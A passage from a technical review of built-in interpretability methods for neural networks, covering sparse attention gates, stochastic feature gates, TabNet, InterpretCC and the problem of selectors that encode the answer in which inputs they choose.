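This doesn't really contradict Meister and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Treviso and Martins call their score a criterion of how plausible an explanation is. A word such as "superb" is a good message whether the classifier used the vector at that word's position, information about the word in a neighbouring vector, or something else that usually accompanies it. Treviso and Martins also argue that sparse attention gives more faithful explanations "by construction", but mixed vectors undermine that inference.

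They also trained an explainer to win the game. It gave the annotators fewer than three words per IMDb review, which let them match the classifier 96.8% of the time, much more often than with any explanation taken from the classifier. This explainer was a separate network that sometimes saw the classifier's answer during training, so its score shows how well a message can work without being part of the computation it explains.

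### Gates on attention edges

Sparsemax in these studies applied to a single layer on top of an encoder. A transformer mixes words through attention in every layer, so sparse attention throughout might limit the mixing itself. Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024), in *SPARTAN*, tried this on a transformer that predicts how objects in a scene will move. Each position starts with a vector for one object. An edge is a connection that lets one position read from another, and each edge has a gate that is either open or closed. The gate opens at random, with a probability that depends on the query at the reading position i and the key at the position j that it reads from:

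probability that gate ij is open = 1 / (1 + exp(−qᵢ · kⱼ))

The gate opens about 95% of the time if the product is 3 and about 5% of the time if it is −3. A smooth approximation to this random choice lets ordinary training adjust the probabilities.

Counting open gates layer by layer would miss indirect routes. If object 2 reads from object 1 in the first layer, and object 3 reads from object 2 in the second, object 1 can influence object 3 even though neither layer has an edge between them. Lei and colleagues therefore multiply the layers' tables of gates together, after adding the identity matrix I for the residual connections:

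paths = (A_L + I) × … × (A₂ + I) × (A₁ + I)

Each entry counts the routes from one input object to one output. An entry can be exactly zero, unlike in attention rollout, which has nearly the same form but uses softmax weights that keep every entry above zero. Training minimises the expected number of routes while keeping the prediction error as low as that of a network with every edge open.

Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN in two simulated worlds where they knew which objects affected one another. SPARTAN's graph of these effects differed from the true one by an average of 1.5 edges in a version of the game Pong and 1.2 in a physics simulation, compared with 6.4 and 6.3 for an ordinary transformer. This comparison favored the ordinary transformer, because the researchers chose the cut-off for its attention weights that best matched the true graph. SPARTAN also predicted the objects' movements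 slightly better in both worlds. On real traffic data, the two models were about equally accurate, and SPARTAN's graph was closer to human labels, which the researchers call subjective. When they removed objects that had no true effect on the prediction, the ordinary transformer's error in the physics simulation changed by 138%, and SPARTAN's changed much less.

### Sparse attention in language models

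Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added the same gates to language models that had already been through training. They used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, with 7 billion, and trained them further under a constraint:

minimise the expected number of open edges, subject to: prediction loss ≤ target

In practice, the algorithm minimises the number of edges plus μ × (loss − target). It raises μ when the loss is above the target, so that accuracy counts for more, and lowers μ when the loss is below it, so that more gates close. The optimisation took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single graphics processor.

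GPT-2 ended up with 0.22% of its edges and OLMo with 0.44%. The target losses were slightly higher than the original ones, at 3.50 against 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 against 2.25 for OLMo. OLMo did nearly as well as before on a range of standard tests. In GPT-2, the heavy attention to the first token disappeared from the sixth layer onward, so the sparse model has little need for an attention sink there. Top-k attention could not have produced this sparsity pattern, because even k = 1 would keep one edge per query, and the sparse GPT-2 has far fewer.

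Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits, small sets of parts that account for a behaviour. They gave each model pairs of prompts with different correct answers, and ranked the attention heads and edges by how much the answer changed when they replaced a part's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other. They counted how many of the top-ranked parts it took to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. For copying the next letter of a repeated sequence, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across all tasks and both models, the original circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times as many heads as the sparse ones and 5.4 to 97 times as many edges.

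Part of the reduction in edges is automatic, because training had closed more than 99% of them and a closed edge can't belong to a circuit. The smaller number of heads is better evidence that the computation became simpler, but the sparse GPT-2 also computes differently from the original. Only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in both models, and individual edges overlapped by 5% to 10%, barely above the 2% to 5% expected from randomly matched heads. A company that deployed the original model therefore could not use the sparse model's circuits to explain the original's decisions.

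### Whether fewer edges mean fewer inputs

Draye and colleagues' edges connect internal positions, so Meister and colleagues' objection still applies to each edge on its own. For example, given the words "The opposite of 'large' is", the sparse GPT-2 predicts "small". Five late attention heads carry most of the link from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. All five read from the position of "large" and write to the last position. The keys that determine whether they read from that position depend strongly on features for "opposite" as well as "large". The five edges don't show the effect of "opposite", so someone who looked only at them would conclude that the answer came from "large". The researchers found the effect only by tracing the computation further back.

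Fewer edges make that tracing easier. Finding which attention components carry each link took minutes per prompt instead of hours, because the researchers could skip the closed edges, and a link in the sparse GPT-2 needed one-sixteenth as many pairs of positions on average. This makes the method more practical for tracing than a single sparse layer on top of a recurrent encoder, where the encoder mixes the inputs in ways the attention weights don't show.

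It is less clear whether the gain extends to a short list of input words. Lei and colleagues penalised complete routes from inputs to outputs, but Draye and colleagues penalised the edges in each layer separately. In a text of 64 tokens, 0.22% is fewer than ten edges per head, or about one or two edges per token per layer across the twelve heads in each of GPT-2's layers. A single incoming edge can double the number of tokens that contribute to a vector, so in the worst case six of GPT-2's twelve layers are enough to connect a position to all 64 tokens. The actual number may be far lower. The path matrix from SPARTAN would give it for any text, but Draye and colleagues report the size of circuits instead.

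A missing route would also guarantee slightly less than a sparsemax zero, because a word whose gate is closed passes on none of its content but can still change the weights on the other words. In both SPARTAN and the sparse language models, the gates act after softmax has divided by the total over all positions, including closed ones. With the earlier scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1, closing the gate on the third word leaves weights of 0.45, 0.37 and 0. If the third score rises to 1.1 and the gate stays closed, the first two weights fall to 0.34 and 0.28.

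Draye and colleagues warn that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour." *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, credits the method with making attention patterns interpretable and says its main limitation is the need to fine-tune a trained model. For identifying influential inputs, a bigger limitation is the lack of a direct test. Deleting a word that has no route to the output should hardly change the prediction. Lei and colleagues ran a version of this test by removing irrelevant objects, and the same could be done with words in the sparse GPT-2.

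## Gates that select inputs

A gate on an input feature multiplies the feature's value by a number at or near 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor. If the gate is exactly 0, the predictor receives a zero whatever the value was. By contrast, a word with an attention weight of zero can still affect the prediction, because an encoder may already have copied information about it into the representations of other words.

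In the small credit network with two hidden units, an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two missed payments scored 50. With the gate on missed payments closed, unit B is zero and the score is 60 no matter how many payments the applicant has missed. Replacing an input with zero causes less trouble here than in leave-one-out, because the predictor was trained on inputs zeroed by closed gates.

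The gates don't show how the predictor uses the inputs they let through. In this example, they let through both income and debt, but they don't show that debt halved unit A.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the selector, the part of the network that decides which gates to open. Suppose the selector always closes the gate on missed payments, and opens the gate on debt only for applicants who have missed at least one payment. This applicant scores 80 with no missed payments, because the debt stays hidden, and 60 with one missed payment, because the debt gets through. The missed payment lowers the score by 20 points even though its gate is closed both times. In the extreme case, called encoding, the answer can be read from the pattern of open gates alone.

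### Training a yes/no choice

A gate that can only be 0 or 1 can't change gradually, so it provides no gradient for training. Trying every combination of open and closed gates is also impractical, since 30 features already allow more than a billion combinations.

The usual solution is to open each gate at random during training and to learn the probabilities. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) uses this objective:

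minimise: average prediction loss + λ × expected number of open gates

The expected number of open gates is the sum of their probabilities of being open. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.50 and 0.02 it is 1.47, so at λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.147. Changing one gate from always closed to always open adds 0.1 to the penalty, which is worthwhile only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.1. A larger λ leaves fewer gates open, but nobody can tell in advance how many. *SAND* (2025) points out that a user who wants a particular number of features has to search over values of λ.

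The average loss changes smoothly with the probabilities, but gradients estimated from random yes/no draws vary too much for training to work well. Designers therefore replace the yes/no draw with a continuous one, known as a relaxation. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation, for a single gate, draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = sigmoid((log α + log u − log(1 − u)) / β)

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts α, and s comes out above one half with probability α / (1 + α), or 80% of the time if α = 4. The temperature β is fixed, and a low one puts nearly every draw close to 0 or 1. But s never reaches 0 exactly, so the designer still needs a cut-off.

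The hard concrete gate, from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (2017), removes this need. It stretches s to a wider range, say from −0.1 to 1.1, and then clips the result to between 0 and 1. A draw of 0.05 becomes −0.04 after stretching and exactly 0 after clipping.

*Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* uses a simpler formula with bell-curve noise:

z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε))

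Here μ is the trained number and ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.5, the three probabilities above correspond to μ = 0.82, 0 and −1.03. The noise is switched off after training, leaving gates of 0.82, 0 and 0, so the gate that was open half the time ends up closed. The value 0.82 does not measure the input's importance, because the next layer can offset it with a larger weight. The gates settled at 0 or 1 in the paper's synthetic tests, but for weaker signals the paper recommends stopping training early and applying a cut-off such as 0.5.

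The noise also lets a feature return after its gate closes early in training. Without noise, the feature would stop receiving a gradient and stay excluded permanently. In one run with noise, a useful feature came back after about 4,000 passes through the data.

### One selection for every case

Stochastic gates have one μ per feature, so the trained network uses the same gates for everyone. This removes the loophole in the credit example, because the selection doesn't depend on the individual case. If a feature's gate is closed, no value of that feature can change any prediction, just as if the lender had deleted the column and trained without it. An auditor couldn't get this assurance from attention weights, as Pruthi and colleagues' networks showed. But the assurance covers only the column itself, since a network that never receives an applicant's sex may still infer it from other columns.

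Global gates can remove most of a network's inputs without hurting accuracy. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* reports a network that kept only two of the 221 features in a breast-cancer survival dataset. Its concordance index, roughly the share of patient pairs whose order of survival the model predicts correctly, was 0.633, compared with 0.612 for a network that used every feature.

*LassoNet* (2019) gets the same guarantee without random gates. It adds a direct linear connection to an ordinary network g:

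output = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + g(x)

A penalty on the size of the direct weights pushes many of them to exactly zero. A constraint also prevents any weight from feature j into the first layer of g from exceeding M × |θⱼ|. With M = 10 and a direct weight of 0.05, those weights can't exceed 0.5, and with a direct weight of zero they must all be zero. A feature that matters only in combination with others still needs some direct weight, but M allows that weight to be small. A newer method, *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025), multiplies each feature's first-layer weights by trained factors. On six datasets, two of its three versions were more accurate than LassoNet at almost every number of features, while the third and simplest was often less accurate.

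A global selection explains a single decision only coarsely, because every applicant gets the same list of inputs. *GRAFT* (2026), which puts stochastic gates in a survival model, describes the result as "population-level feature importance". *Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (2023) offers a compromise in which the gates depend on a few chosen context variables. A hospital could make the choice of lab tests the predictor receives depend only on the patient's age, and would then know that no lab value had influenced that choice.

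### A selection for each case

Other designs use a selector that takes in the whole example and chooses which of its inputs to keep. L2X trains the selector to pick the features that carry the most information about the output. INVASE adds a baseline network that receives every feature, and rewards the selector when a predictor given only the selected features performs nearly as well as the baseline.

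Arık and Pfister (2019), in *TabNet*, compared both with their own network, TabNet, on synthetic data. In the dataset called Syn4, feature 11 determines whether the output depends on features 1 and 2 or on features 3 to 6. The figures below are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing, on the three datasets whose relevant features vary from case to case:

| Inputs used | Syn4 | Syn5 | Syn6 |
|---|---|---|---|
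| All features | 0.558 | 0.662 | 0.692 |
| Only features that ever matter | 0.774 | 0.784 | 0.858 |
| L2X's selection | 0.678 | 0.709 | 0.827 |
| INVASE's selection | 0.787 | 0.784 | 0.877 |
| TabNet's selection | 0.776 | 0.789 | 0.878 |

Most of the improvement comes from dropping features that never matter, which global gates could also do. Choosing features separately for each case adds 0.02 at most. These scores measure only prediction, so they don't show whether a method selected the right features in each case.

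For text, extractive rationale models choose some of the words and pass only those to a second network. Because the second network receives the raw words, no encoder can pass it information about the words left out. In one such model, FRESH, one network scores the words, a second step cuts out a continuous passage, and another network classifies the passage. Training the classifier separately avoids the gradient problem. In *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global Mixture of Experts*, Swamy, Montariol and colleagues (2025) compared FRESH with a network that read the full text. FRESH was nearly as accurate on news topics (88.7% against 89.9%) but much less accurate on sentences from film reviews (82.1% against 91.1%).

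The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting network from 2019, weights its input variables with "variable selection networks." At each time step, a small network turns each variable into a vector, and softmax sets the weights for averaging these vectors. Because each vector comes from a single variable, the weights are easier to interpret than attention weights over vectors that mix variables. But softmax never returns zero, so every variable still reaches the predictor, despite the networks' name.

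### TabNet step by step

TabNet works on tables of data and selects inputs several times for each case, usually in three to ten steps. At each step it does the following:

1. It scores every feature, multiplies the scores by a factor P that discourages reuse, and applies sparsemax to get a mask, which gives each feature a share.
2. It multiplies each feature's value by its share and passes the results through four layers. These produce one list of numbers, d, for the output and another, a, for computing the next mask.
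3. It updates P by multiplying each feature's factor by γ minus its share. With γ = 1, no later step can use a feature that has had a full share, and a larger γ allows more reuse.

TabNet then replaces negative numbers in each step's d with zero, adds the lists together and applies a final linear layer.

Suppose that at the first step income, debt and missed payments have the scores from the sparsemax example, so their shares are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With γ = 1, the factors for the next step are 0.4, 0.6 and 1. If the new scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, multiplying them by the factors gives 0.08, 0.3 and 0.9, and the second mask is 0, 0.2 and 0.8.

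To get one list per case, Arık and Pfister weight each mask by the sum of the positive numbers in that step's d. Suppose d is (2, 0) at the first step and (3, 3) at the second, so that the masks get weights of 2 and 6:

| Feature | First step | Second step | Total | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 × 0.6 | 6 × 0 | 1.2 | 15% |
| Debt | 2 × 0.4 | 6 × 0.2 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Missed payments | 2 × 0 | 6 × 0.8 | 4.8 | 60% |

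These shares don't depend on the final layer's weights. If that layer multiplies each step's first number by 1 and its second by −1, the first step contributes 2 to the score and the second step contributes 3 − 3 = 0. Missed payments still get 60% of the combined mask, although the only step that received them added nothing to the score.

The masks have other limits, which Arık and Pfister partly acknowledge. They write that a share would correspond to a feature's importance if the layers in each step were linear, but those layers are nonlinear. The combined mask, like attention weights, has no signs. TabNet also computes the first mask from an unmasked pass over all the features, so a feature with a zero in every mask can still affect the output by changing which other features get through.

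Arık and Pfister support the masks mostly by showing that they look plausible. On two synthetic datasets, the masks were almost zero for irrelevant features. Arık and Pfister trained these networks on 10 million examples, rather than the 10,000 used for the AUCs above, because that gave sharper masks. When TabNet classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous, odor got 43% of the importance, which is sensible because odor alone is enough for more than 98.5% accuracy. On census data, the paper describes TabNet's ranking of 12 features as consistent with those of established methods. Its rank correlation with SHAP's ranking is 0.64, and SHAP ranks marital status second while TabNet ranks it ninth. None of these comparisons measures how the output changes when a feature changes.

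*InterpreTabNet* (2024) argues that TabNet's masks overlap from step to step, with no obvious way to reconcile them, and trains the network to keep them apart. This makes the masks easier to read but doesn't fix the formula that combines them. Researchers still use the masks as explanations, for example of genetic variants in *Prostate-VarBench* (2025). *One scale to rule them all* (2026), a study of how cells survive radiation, credits TabNet with "intrinsic interpretability".

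### InterpretCC and groups of inputs

InterpretCC, designed by Swamy and colleagues, has two versions. In feature gating, a selector takes the whole case as input and uses Gumbel-softmax with a cut-off to choose features for a predictor. In group routing, people or a language model first sort the features into groups, and each group gets its own small network. The selector gives each group a weight, often zero, and the output is the weighted sum of the small networks' predictions.

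They tested both on predicting whether students would pass four online courses, and on medical, text and synthetic data. The figures are average accuracies in percent over three training runs:

| Data | Ordinary network | Feature gating | Group routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four online courses | 76.2 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
| Breast cancer | 89.7 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| News topics | 89.9 | 85.7 | 90.4 |
| Film-review sentences | 91.1 | 88.2 | 91.8 |
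| Synthetic | 86.7 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

Feature gating did much worse than the ordinary network on breast cancer, and Swamy and colleagues suggest that this task needs more of the features. The dataset has only 569 patients, about 57 of them in the test set, so the gap amounts to six or seven patients. The group-routing figure for the courses is inflated because it uses the best of three groupings for each course. When the same grouping is used for every course, the averages are 75.1, 77.1 and 78.0, so group routing has little or no advantage over the ordinary network.

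Feature gating used about 10% of the 45 features for the courses, about 40% of the 30 features for breast cancer, and 60% of the words in the film-review sentences, which average only seven words.

Swamy and colleagues say a teacher can learn from InterpretCC that two aspects of a student's behavior were selected and that "the model did not use any other aspects to make this prediction". That is true of the predictor but not of the selector, an opaque network that reads all 45 features. They defend the opaque selector by arguing that teachers can act on which features the predictor used, but not on why the selector chose them. In group routing, however, the selector's weights also multiply the small networks' predictions, so a feature in a closed group can change the output by changing the weight on an open group. The paper lists InterpretCC's faithfulness as "always 100" based on its design,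 not on an ablation test.

In a user study, 56 teachers compared explanations of predictions for four students in one course. They rated feature gating 3.78 out of 5 overall and group routing 3.41. SENN, which explains predictions through learned concepts, got 3.38, and NAM, which adds up a separate score for each feature, got 3.20. The teachers found SENN's explanations slightly more complete than feature gating's. Swamy and colleagues caution that the presentation may have affected the ratings. The study measured teachers' preferences, so it is evidence of plausibility and usefulness, not of faithfulness.

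### Accuracy against boosted trees

The usual competitors on tabular data are boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Arık and Pfister reported large improvements with TabNet, such as 97.0% accuracy on a forest-cover dataset, against 89.3% for XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program. On four business and census datasets, however, TabNet matched XGBoost or did slightly worse.

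Recent comparisons are much larger but provide little evidence about gates. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran boosted trees, neural networks and a pretrained model on up to 3,030 datasets and found no overall winner. Their neural networks were a plain two-layer network, a refined version of it called RealMLP, and a ResNet, none of which is designed to select inputs. In *TabArena* (2025), RealMLP and some other recent networks matched or beat boosted trees on 51 datasets. *TabBioMed* (2026) found boosted trees still competitive on 94 biomedical datasets.

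Habib, Doretto and Adjeroh (2026), in *DynaTab*, tested a network with a gating layer. They report significant gains over 45 other methods on 36 datasets, particularly those with many features. But the network also reorders the features and can apply attention to them, so the overall result doesn't show how much the gates helped. They also note that a plain network or a linear model with a sparsity penalty can beat more advanced designs when a dataset has many features and few cases.

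Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to choose a gated network over boosted trees. Boosted trees also provide the same guarantee as global gates, since a model can't depend on a feature that none of its trees uses.

### Whether retraining selects the same inputs

A selection can accurately show which inputs one trained network uses and still change when the network is retrained. If two lab values carry nearly the same information, chance may decide which gate stays open. This doesn't undermine an explanation of one network's decision, but it matters if a researcher takes the selected genes to be the cause of a disease, or if a lender retrains its model and gives an identical applicant different reasons.

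The type of gate affects how consistently a network selects the same inputs. *Feature Selection using Stochastic Gates* trained networks to tell handwritten 3s from 8s using about six pixels, starting from 20 different random settings. Its bell-curve gates selected pixels much more consistently than hard concrete gates did, and the number of pixels selected had a variance of 1, compared with 3.8 for hard concrete gates. Accuracy was similar, at 92.4% and 91.7% respectively. The paper attributes the less consistent selection to the noise in the hard concrete formula, which produces extreme values more often.

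Other studies measure stability with the Jaccard index, the number of features that two selections share divided by the number that appear in either. In *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026), LassoNet scored 0.66, so two runs selecting equally many features shared about 80% of them. Extra training terms designed to stabilise the selection raised the index to 0.71. *EntryPrune* (2024), a method that swaps features in and out of a network's input layer, scored only 0.13 when it selected 50 of the 784 pixels in images of digits, so two runs shared 11 or 12 pixels. A setting that raised the index to 0.21 lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 91.5%. In the same paper, LassoNet was generally much more stable, perhaps because it starts with every feature and removes them gradually, while EntryPrune starts from a random subset.

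Methods without gates have the same problem. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) selected 100 diagnosis codes from hospital records on repeated random samples of the training data. The index was 0.77 for boosted trees with SHAP and 0.69 for a sparse linear model.

When thousands of inputs are correlated, a gate may not select the same ones on every run. *You Only Train Once* (2025) selects 64 genes out of 10,000 and reports that the overlap across three runs was over a thousand times what would be expected by chance. However, the three lists would share only about 0.003 genes by chance, so an overlap of just three genes would be enough to support that claim. The biological processes associated with the selected genes were much more consistent than the genes themselves.

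## When the selection itself reveals the answer

Imagine a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs and explains each answer with a single pixel. Its selector receives the whole photograph and passes one pixel to the predictor, choosing the top-left pixel for a cat and the bottom-right pixel for a dog. The predictor is always right because it only has to check which corner the pixel came from, but the pixel may show the same grey carpet either way. This is an example of encoding, because the selector has already classified the photograph and is using the pixel's position to pass on the answer.

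*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "certification of exclusion" for the guarantee that unselected inputs contribute nothing to the prediction. As in the credit example, this guarantee doesn't cover the selector. If someone replaces the cat with a dog and leaves both corners unchanged, the selector picks the other corner and the prediction changes.

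### Why joint training rewards encoding

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to training the selector and predictor together, as L2X and INVASE do. INVASE in effect maximises the average log-probability of the correct label, minus a penalty of λ for each selected input, like the penalty on open stochastic gates. With λ = 0.1, selecting only the corner pixel incurs a penalty of 0.1 and allows perfect predictions. Selecting 40 pixels around the animal's ears and muzzle incurs a penalty of 4 and can't make the predictions any better. L2X instead limits the number of inputs directly, but any limit still allows the corner pixel. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the inputs fully determine the label, and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the solution with the best penalised score never selects more than one input.

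A selection can carry a lot of information. In an image of 784 pixels, there are 784 ways to choose one pixel and 306,936 ways to choose two, which is enough to encode the selector's confidence as well as the class.

Joint training can also leave out inputs that only determine which other inputs matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan may best predict whether the patient will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin result and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor can then infer whether troponin was abnormal from which image it gets, so selecting troponin too would add a penalty without improving the prediction. A doctor reading the explanation wouldn't learn that troponin mattered.

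### EVAL-X and REAL-X

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on examples in which each input has a 50% chance of being hidden, whatever the example contains. The pattern of hidden inputs then gives no information about the label, so EVAL-X has to learn from the visible values. Given one corner pixel of carpet, it could only guess between cat and dog. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains its own predictor in the same way and trains the selector to choose inputs that help this predictor. They also built BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly, to check that any improvement came from training them separately.

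They tested all four methods on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. A network that received the whole image reached 97.8% accuracy. For each method, they used the setting that selected the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of that accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
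| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel, much like the cat and dog network. Its accuracy under EVAL-X was 11.4%, about what a classifier would get by always guessing the same digit.

The other rows are harder to interpret. EVAL-X trains on images with half the pixels hidden at random, which almost always leaves between 330 and 450 visible. A much smaller selection is unlike that training data, which may partly explain a low score. INVASE chose much the same pixels for every digit, so its selections could reveal little about which digit was shown, and encoding may not explain most of its drop. REAL-X also has an advantage, because its selector was trained with a predictor of the same kind as EVAL-X.

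This problem doesn't arise in their synthetic data, which has only 11 features and therefore 2,048 possible selections. They trained a separate network for each selection, and the resulting AUCs were within 0.03 of EVAL-X's. As in Syn4, feature 11 determines which others matter. REAL-X selected it every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. On one dataset, INVASE had a higher AUC than REAL-X when each method used its own predictor (0.803 against 0.782), but a lower AUC when EVAL-X scored both (0.740 against 0.774). REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE, up to 11% of its selections compared with about 3%.

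Jethani and colleagues then used chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X's fell from 74.3% to 51.7%, so both ended up close to guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions contained enough information for a diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. These rankings are relevant to encoding because radiologists can judge whether a region contains medical evidence, but the rankings don't show that the predictor used that evidence as a radiologist would.

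### A definition, and the scores that encoding can fool

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. A selection is encoding if, for some explanations that actually occur,

P(label | selected values, and the fact that the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | selected values)

One of their examples has three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label equals a 90% of the time when c is 1, and b 90% of the time when c is 0. The selector shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, but never shows c, just as the earlier selector left out troponin. If we know only that a is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (when c is 1) and 0.5 (when c is 0). If we also know that the selector chose a, the probability is 0.9, so the choice itself gives us information about the label.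 A selector that always picks the same inputs, as global gates do, can't reveal anything through its choice.

Retraining doesn't reliably detect encoding. If researchers retrain a network on only the selected inputs, the new network can learn the code, a risk that *Don't be fooled* (2023) also points out. ROAR removes the selected inputs and retrains on the rest. This would expose the corner-pixel code, because the remaining pixels still show the cat. But in the three-input example, once a is removed, b and c carry no information about the label, so ROAR gives the encoding selection its best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove that a similar score based on FRESH has the same flaw.

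EVAL-X does better, since Puli and colleagues prove that it never gives its best possible score, measured by average log-probability, to an encoding selection. But an encoding selection can still beat a non-encoding one that is less informative. In the example, the encoding selection, which shows a or b depending on c, scores −0.44. Always showing a doesn't encode and scores −0.61, while showing the relevant input together with c doesn't encode either and scores −0.33. If the user allows only one input, the selection that scores −0.33 isn't available, and the encoding selection scores highest.

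REAL-X has this weakness too. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, with colours on the left and photographs of animals on the right. The colours determined which animal set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, in every image it picked the relevant animal and left out the colour.

Accuracy is a worse measure than log-probability here. Given only a, EVAL-X's best guess is that the label equals a, which is right 90% of the time, as often as if it also had c. This may explain why *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reports encoding methods with optimal EVAL-X scores, which appears to conflict with the proof. Those scores are accuracy and AUC, whereas the proof concerns log-probability.

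Hsia and colleagues also inflated comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detects whether the input is a whole review, only the highlighted words or only the remaining words, and adjusts the classifier's confidence accordingly. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and reached 0.65 even for random highlights, while the predictions for whole reviews did not change.

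Puli and colleagues' score, STRIPE-X, starts from EVAL-X's log-probability and subtracts α times the information that the choice of inputs adds about the label. They prove that a large enough α puts any given encoding selection below every non-encoding one. With the α of 20 they used, the proof guarantees this ordering for a yes/no label if the choice adds more than a twentieth of a bit on average, but a selection that adds less may still outscore a non-encoding one. Trained networks estimate the added information, and α multiplies their errors too.

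They also found encoding in explanations written by the language model Llama 3. The model read short texts that used one adjective to describe the writer's day and another to describe a film. Some texts then gave an instruction to swap the two. They asked the model to list every word it had relied on. In more than 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

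Post-hoc methods can encode information too. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) tested masks made from saliency scores on tasks with known logical rules. Masks from several methods rarely encoded anything under simple rules, but the masks consistently encoded information under more complex rules based on "exactly one of these is true".

### Rationales made of punctuation

Researchers working on text had found the same failure earlier and called it degeneration. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that picks the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other, and warns that full stops and commas could encode the class in the same way. In one experiment on beer reviews, an ordinary rationale model tended to select colour words such as "yellow". The paper suggests the selector had divided the colours into positive and negative groups.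 The model was 76.4% accurate with these rationales, compared with 82.3% for a network that read the full reviews.

To prevent this, the paper adds another network that tries to predict the label from the words left out. Training rewards the selector when this network does badly. If the selector picks only a full stop, the useful words are all left out and the added network does well, so training pushes the selector to include them. The researchers tested this on a selector that first predicted the label and then chose 10% of the words, which makes it easy to encode the label in the choice of words. Adding the network raised the share of selected words in passages that people had marked as relevant from 68% to 86%, while accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.2%.

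This remedy has the same weakness as ROAR, because both check only whether the unselected inputs can predict the label. In the example with three inputs they can't, so the encoding selection passes. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) also describes the added network as only a partial solution to the problem of selectors that predict the label themselves.

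Most later remedies give the predictor some contact with the full text, making it less likely to learn a private code. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several. A2R uses soft attention to feed in information from the full text, FR makes the selector and predictor share an encoder, and DAR uses a module trained on full texts to check that the rationale matches the original. DARE instead reduces the information that the selected and unselected parts share.

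Liu and colleagues warn that such methods can still fail, and propose training against an attacker. The attacker selects words that make the predictor give the wrong label. The predictor then learns to treat those words as uninformative by giving every class the same probability. They report better results than recent methods on six text and two graph datasets.

The evidence for the cause of the problem is weaker. A predictor trained on a random 10% of each beer review reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. But the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had memorised the training examples. A selector could later turn such accidental patterns into a code, but this experiment doesn't show that happening.

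Encoding remains a problem in practice. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that its rationale network degenerated in most cases, usually by revealing the answer through the position of the selected sentence. The paper's check divides each document into ten parts and rejects versions of the network whose selections for different classes differ by more than 20% in any part. This catches codes based on position but not on particular words.

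### Whether a leaking selection is still an explanation

One could defend the corner pixel as a built-in explanation. The predictor received only this top-left pixel. The network computes the selection, the selection determines the output, and overriding it would change the output. This meets Gao and colleagues' requirement that a readable component lie on the computation path.

All of this is correct, but it doesn't tell us which inputs mattered to the network as a whole. The cat's ears and muzzle determined which pixel the selector chose, and therefore the answer, but the explanation leaves them out. Puli and colleagues similarly object that an encoding explanation isn't faithful to the process that produced it, because unselected inputs control the explanation. InterpretCC's claim to be 100% faithful by design therefore needs a test that includes its selector.

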